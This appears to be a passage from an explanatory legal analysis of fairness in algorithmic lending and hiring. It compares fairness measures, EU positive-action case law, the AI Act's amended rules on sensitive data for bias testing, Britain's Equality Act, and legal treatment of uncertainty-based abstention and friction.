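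Direct discrimination also requires a comparison with someone in a similar situation. Claimants can compare themselves with a hypothetical person, but it is hard to say who counts as similar when a model uses hundreds of inputs and applicants see only their own results. Treating people with the same score as similar would assume that the score is fair, which the claimant may dispute.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examine how this case law differs from statistical measures of fairness. They conclude that European courts rely too much on context for anyone to automate the legal test. But they propose a statistic that could serve as evidence by comparing selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B have high incomes, and a lender approves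 80 per cent of high earners and 20 per cent of low earners in each group. The overall approval rates are 56 per cent for group A and 44 per cent for group B, but income accounts for the whole gap.

### Measures that preserve inequality

Replacing "have high incomes" with "would repay" gives the original loan example, with the same numbers. Requiring equal error rates is therefore a version of the same test, with the label as the difference that excuses a gap. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) object in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that developers often adopt this version without asking whether the label should excuse a gap.

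Wachter and colleagues call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicted every label correctly would always satisfy it. Equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration all qualify. If 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B would repay a loan, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people and satisfy all three measures, whatever history led to the difference. Measures that a perfectly accurate model can fail, such as equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness, are "bias transforming". Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected characteristic.

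Wachter and colleagues base their legal argument on the purpose of EU law, which they take to be substantive equality. This means removing the obstacles that hold some groups back as well as applying the same rules to everyone. If a firm uses a preserving measure in a field with a history of unjustified inequality, a claimant can cite that history as evidence that the firm's model disadvantages the affected group. The firm then has to prove necessity, which they expect to be difficult because a transforming measure was available. They do not think preserving measures are illegal, and they recommend them for diagnosing problems. They also accept them for decisions when the labels are certain, as with a biopsy result.

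A lender could reply that an alternative counts against necessity only if it achieves the lender's aim. Lowering group B's threshold to equalise approval rates would add 120 borrowers, 84 of whom would default. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that equal approval rates could bankrupt people and deepen inequality. The argument against necessity is stronger when the label records past prejudice, such as managers' unfair ratings, because reproducing those ratings does not help an employer find good workers.

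A lender can also satisfy a transforming measure without changing any of its decisions. The lender that approves the same share of high earners in each group, and the same share of low earners, satisfies one and still has its 12-point gap. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose whichever comparison makes them look best, and want firms to publish their choice so that others can challenge it.

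A law's purpose does not always create a duty. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the Court of Justice refused to make employers design pension schemes around women's family responsibilities. Wachter and colleagues accept that EU law contains no clear general duty to dismantle inequality. A court might also want evidence about the particular model, not just about the history of the field.

### Positive action

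A firm that wants to favour a disadvantaged group can try to rely on positive action, the European term for measures that redress past disadvantage. These measures range from targeted advertising to quotas. The directives allow member states to permit positive action but do not require it, and some national laws do not cover private firms. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) trace the limits of positive action through the Court of Justice's decisions on jobs for women.

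| Case | Policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Where women are underrepresented, always choose the woman if two candidates are equally qualified | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilt the balance in his favour | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Set a minimum share of women that reflects their share of graduates in the field, and assess candidates individually | Lawful |
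| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Allow a sufficiently qualified woman to be chosen over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

An employer may therefore use sex to break a tie if it also considers each candidate's circumstances, but it may not give women automatic priority. All these cases are about sex and employment, so it is less certain how the Court would treat a lender that favoured an ethnic minority.

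### Thresholds and reweighing

Suppose the employer with the screening model sets a threshold of 50 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. Of the people who score 30, every woman gets through and no man does, which is the automatic priority that the Court rejected in *Kalanke*. If the model produced a score for every percentage point, a woman with 31 would also get through ahead of a man with 49, as in *Abrahamsson*. To follow *Marschall*, the employer would have to look individually at all 380 men and 120 women in the example who scored 30, which would use up much of the time the model was meant to save.

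It is also unclear what counts as a tie. Weerts and colleagues ask whether an employer could prefer a woman who scores 0.90 to a man who scores 0.92. His higher score may not mean he is better qualified, because the scores don't reflect the model's uncertainty, and retraining the model might reverse their order. An employer could treat scores within a certain range as equal, though a judge may struggle to assess whether the range is reasonable.

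Reweighing is easier to defend because it changes the training records and need not use a candidate's sex when deciding their case. Weerts and colleagues argue that many such corrections avoid discrimination and are not positive action. Calling them positive action assumes that the uncorrected data and model were neutral. If supervisors underrated women, for example, a correction that removes the effect of this gives women no advantage over equally good men.

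The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of the dating app Breeze. Its developers asked whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute answered that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

The argument is weaker when the records are accurate. Reweighing could give women a score of 60 and men a score of 40 even though half of each group would do the job well. The effect is close to preferring women over equally qualified men, even if the employer never records anyone's sex when using the model. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare records by nationality, so a court reviewing a similar correction would need to know whether the original records reflected unjustified differences in how the groups were treated.

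### Testing for bias under privacy law

A firm has to measure a gap between groups before it can correct it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but, as Grazioso and colleagues note, not sex or age. A lender can therefore check for a gap between men and women much more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

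The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly addressed this. Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market to examine their data for harmful or discriminatory biases and take steps to prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include those for hiring and assessing people's credit. The article also let these companies use sensitive data for this work in exceptional cases.

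The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to many more organisations. Its preamble describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

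- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
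- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

Some of these conditions make bias testing harder. A lender cannot simply hand the data to an outside auditor, and after deleting the data it cannot use them to check whether the gap has returned.

The table compares the original Act with the amended one. "Deployers" are organisations that use an AI system in their work.

| | AI Act of 2024 | After the Digital Omnibus |
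|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| Start of duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk systems that are, or are part of, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. A lender may therefore already use data on ethnicity to test its model, but Article 10 will not oblige it to look for bias until December 2027. Most systems in use before that date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

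Article 4a removes an obstacle in privacy law but does not make any particular correction lawful. A bank that used ethnicity data to set separate thresholds would still have to defend them under discrimination law. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias, so the choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates remains open.

### The Equality Act in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010, like EU law, prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. It protects nine characteristics: the six that the EU directives cover in employment, plus gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Most of these protections apply to services as well as employment, although financial services have a wide exception for age. Good motives do not excuse direct discrimination, for which "the law admits of no defence", as the judge Lady Hale put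 it.

A practice that causes an indirect disadvantage is lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Under guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, quoted by Wachter and colleagues, it is not legitimate to discriminate merely because it is cheaper. A lender would therefore need a reason beyond cost to reject a less discriminatory model, whereas the US Office of Legal Counsel would let American employers reject any alternative that costs more.

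Section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 allows proportionate measures to help groups that are disadvantaged, have different needs or are underrepresented. Section 159 has a stricter rule for recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer someone from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only if that person is as qualified as the other candidate and the employer has no general policy of favouring the group. A permanently lower threshold for one group would be such a policy.

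Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

### When the model is uncertain

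*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applies British law to two ways of handling a model's uncertain predictions. "Selective abstention" withholds the prediction, so that a person decides without it. "Selective friction" shows the prediction with a yellow flag meant to make the person slow down and think. The paper analyses hypothetical loan and sentencing decisions from a legal perspective and does not test either method on real users.

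Both methods use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent and rises to one at 50 per cent. For a probability *p*, the formula is

**H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

In the loan example, a score of 50 per cent has an entropy of 1, a score of 30 per cent about 0.88, and scores of 10 and 90 per cent about 0.47. If the lender intervenes when entropy is at least 0.9, it affects 6 per cent of group A and 19 per cent of group B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.8, it affects 44 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B. A small change in an apparently technical setting can therefore change which group bears more of the burden.

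Sargeant and colleagues cite research showing that models are often less certain about groups with little training data, and that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy. Under abstention, members of these groups would more often have to wait for a manual decision, which would depend on the loan officer they got. They think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because entropy is too loosely connected with any protected characteristic. It could well be indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to show why it did not recalibrate the model, use different uncertainty thresholds for different groups or try friction instead. Using different thresholds is doubtful, since choosing a threshold by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination.

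Friction is easier to justify because everyone goes through the same process and the loan officer keeps the model's information. But the officer may treat a flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study by Victoria Angelova and others in which most decisions to override an algorithm were no better than random. They describe the study as evidence about lenders, but it examined judges setting bail. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally preferable to abstention, but that nobody yet knows whether it improves decisions.

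Privacy law may also encourage firms to add a human reviewer who has little effect on decisions. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people subject to a significant decision made without "meaningful human involvement" have a right to information about it, to human intervention and to contest it. A lender might avoid these safeguards by having an officer review each case the model flags, even if the officer almost always agrees with the model. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording when the model flags a case and why the officer followed or rejected its prediction.

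### Europe and the United States compared

Testing a model for racial gaps is easier to defend in the United States, because European privacy law restricts the necessary data. Using the results to choose a less discriminatory model is easier to defend in Europe, where a firm may have to prove that it had no less harmful option. The current US administration objects to adjusting decisions for racial outcomes. Preferring a candidate from an underrepresented group in a genuine tie is also safer in Europe, because EU and British legislation expressly allows positive action, while American employers rely on two old decisions that the Supreme Court may narrow. Correcting inaccurate data is relatively safe in both places, but separate cut-offs for different groups are risky in both and illegal on American employment tests. The underlying difference is that European legislation allows some unequal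 treatment to make up for past disadvantage, whereas the US Supreme Court increasingly treats racial classification as wrong even when it is meant to help.
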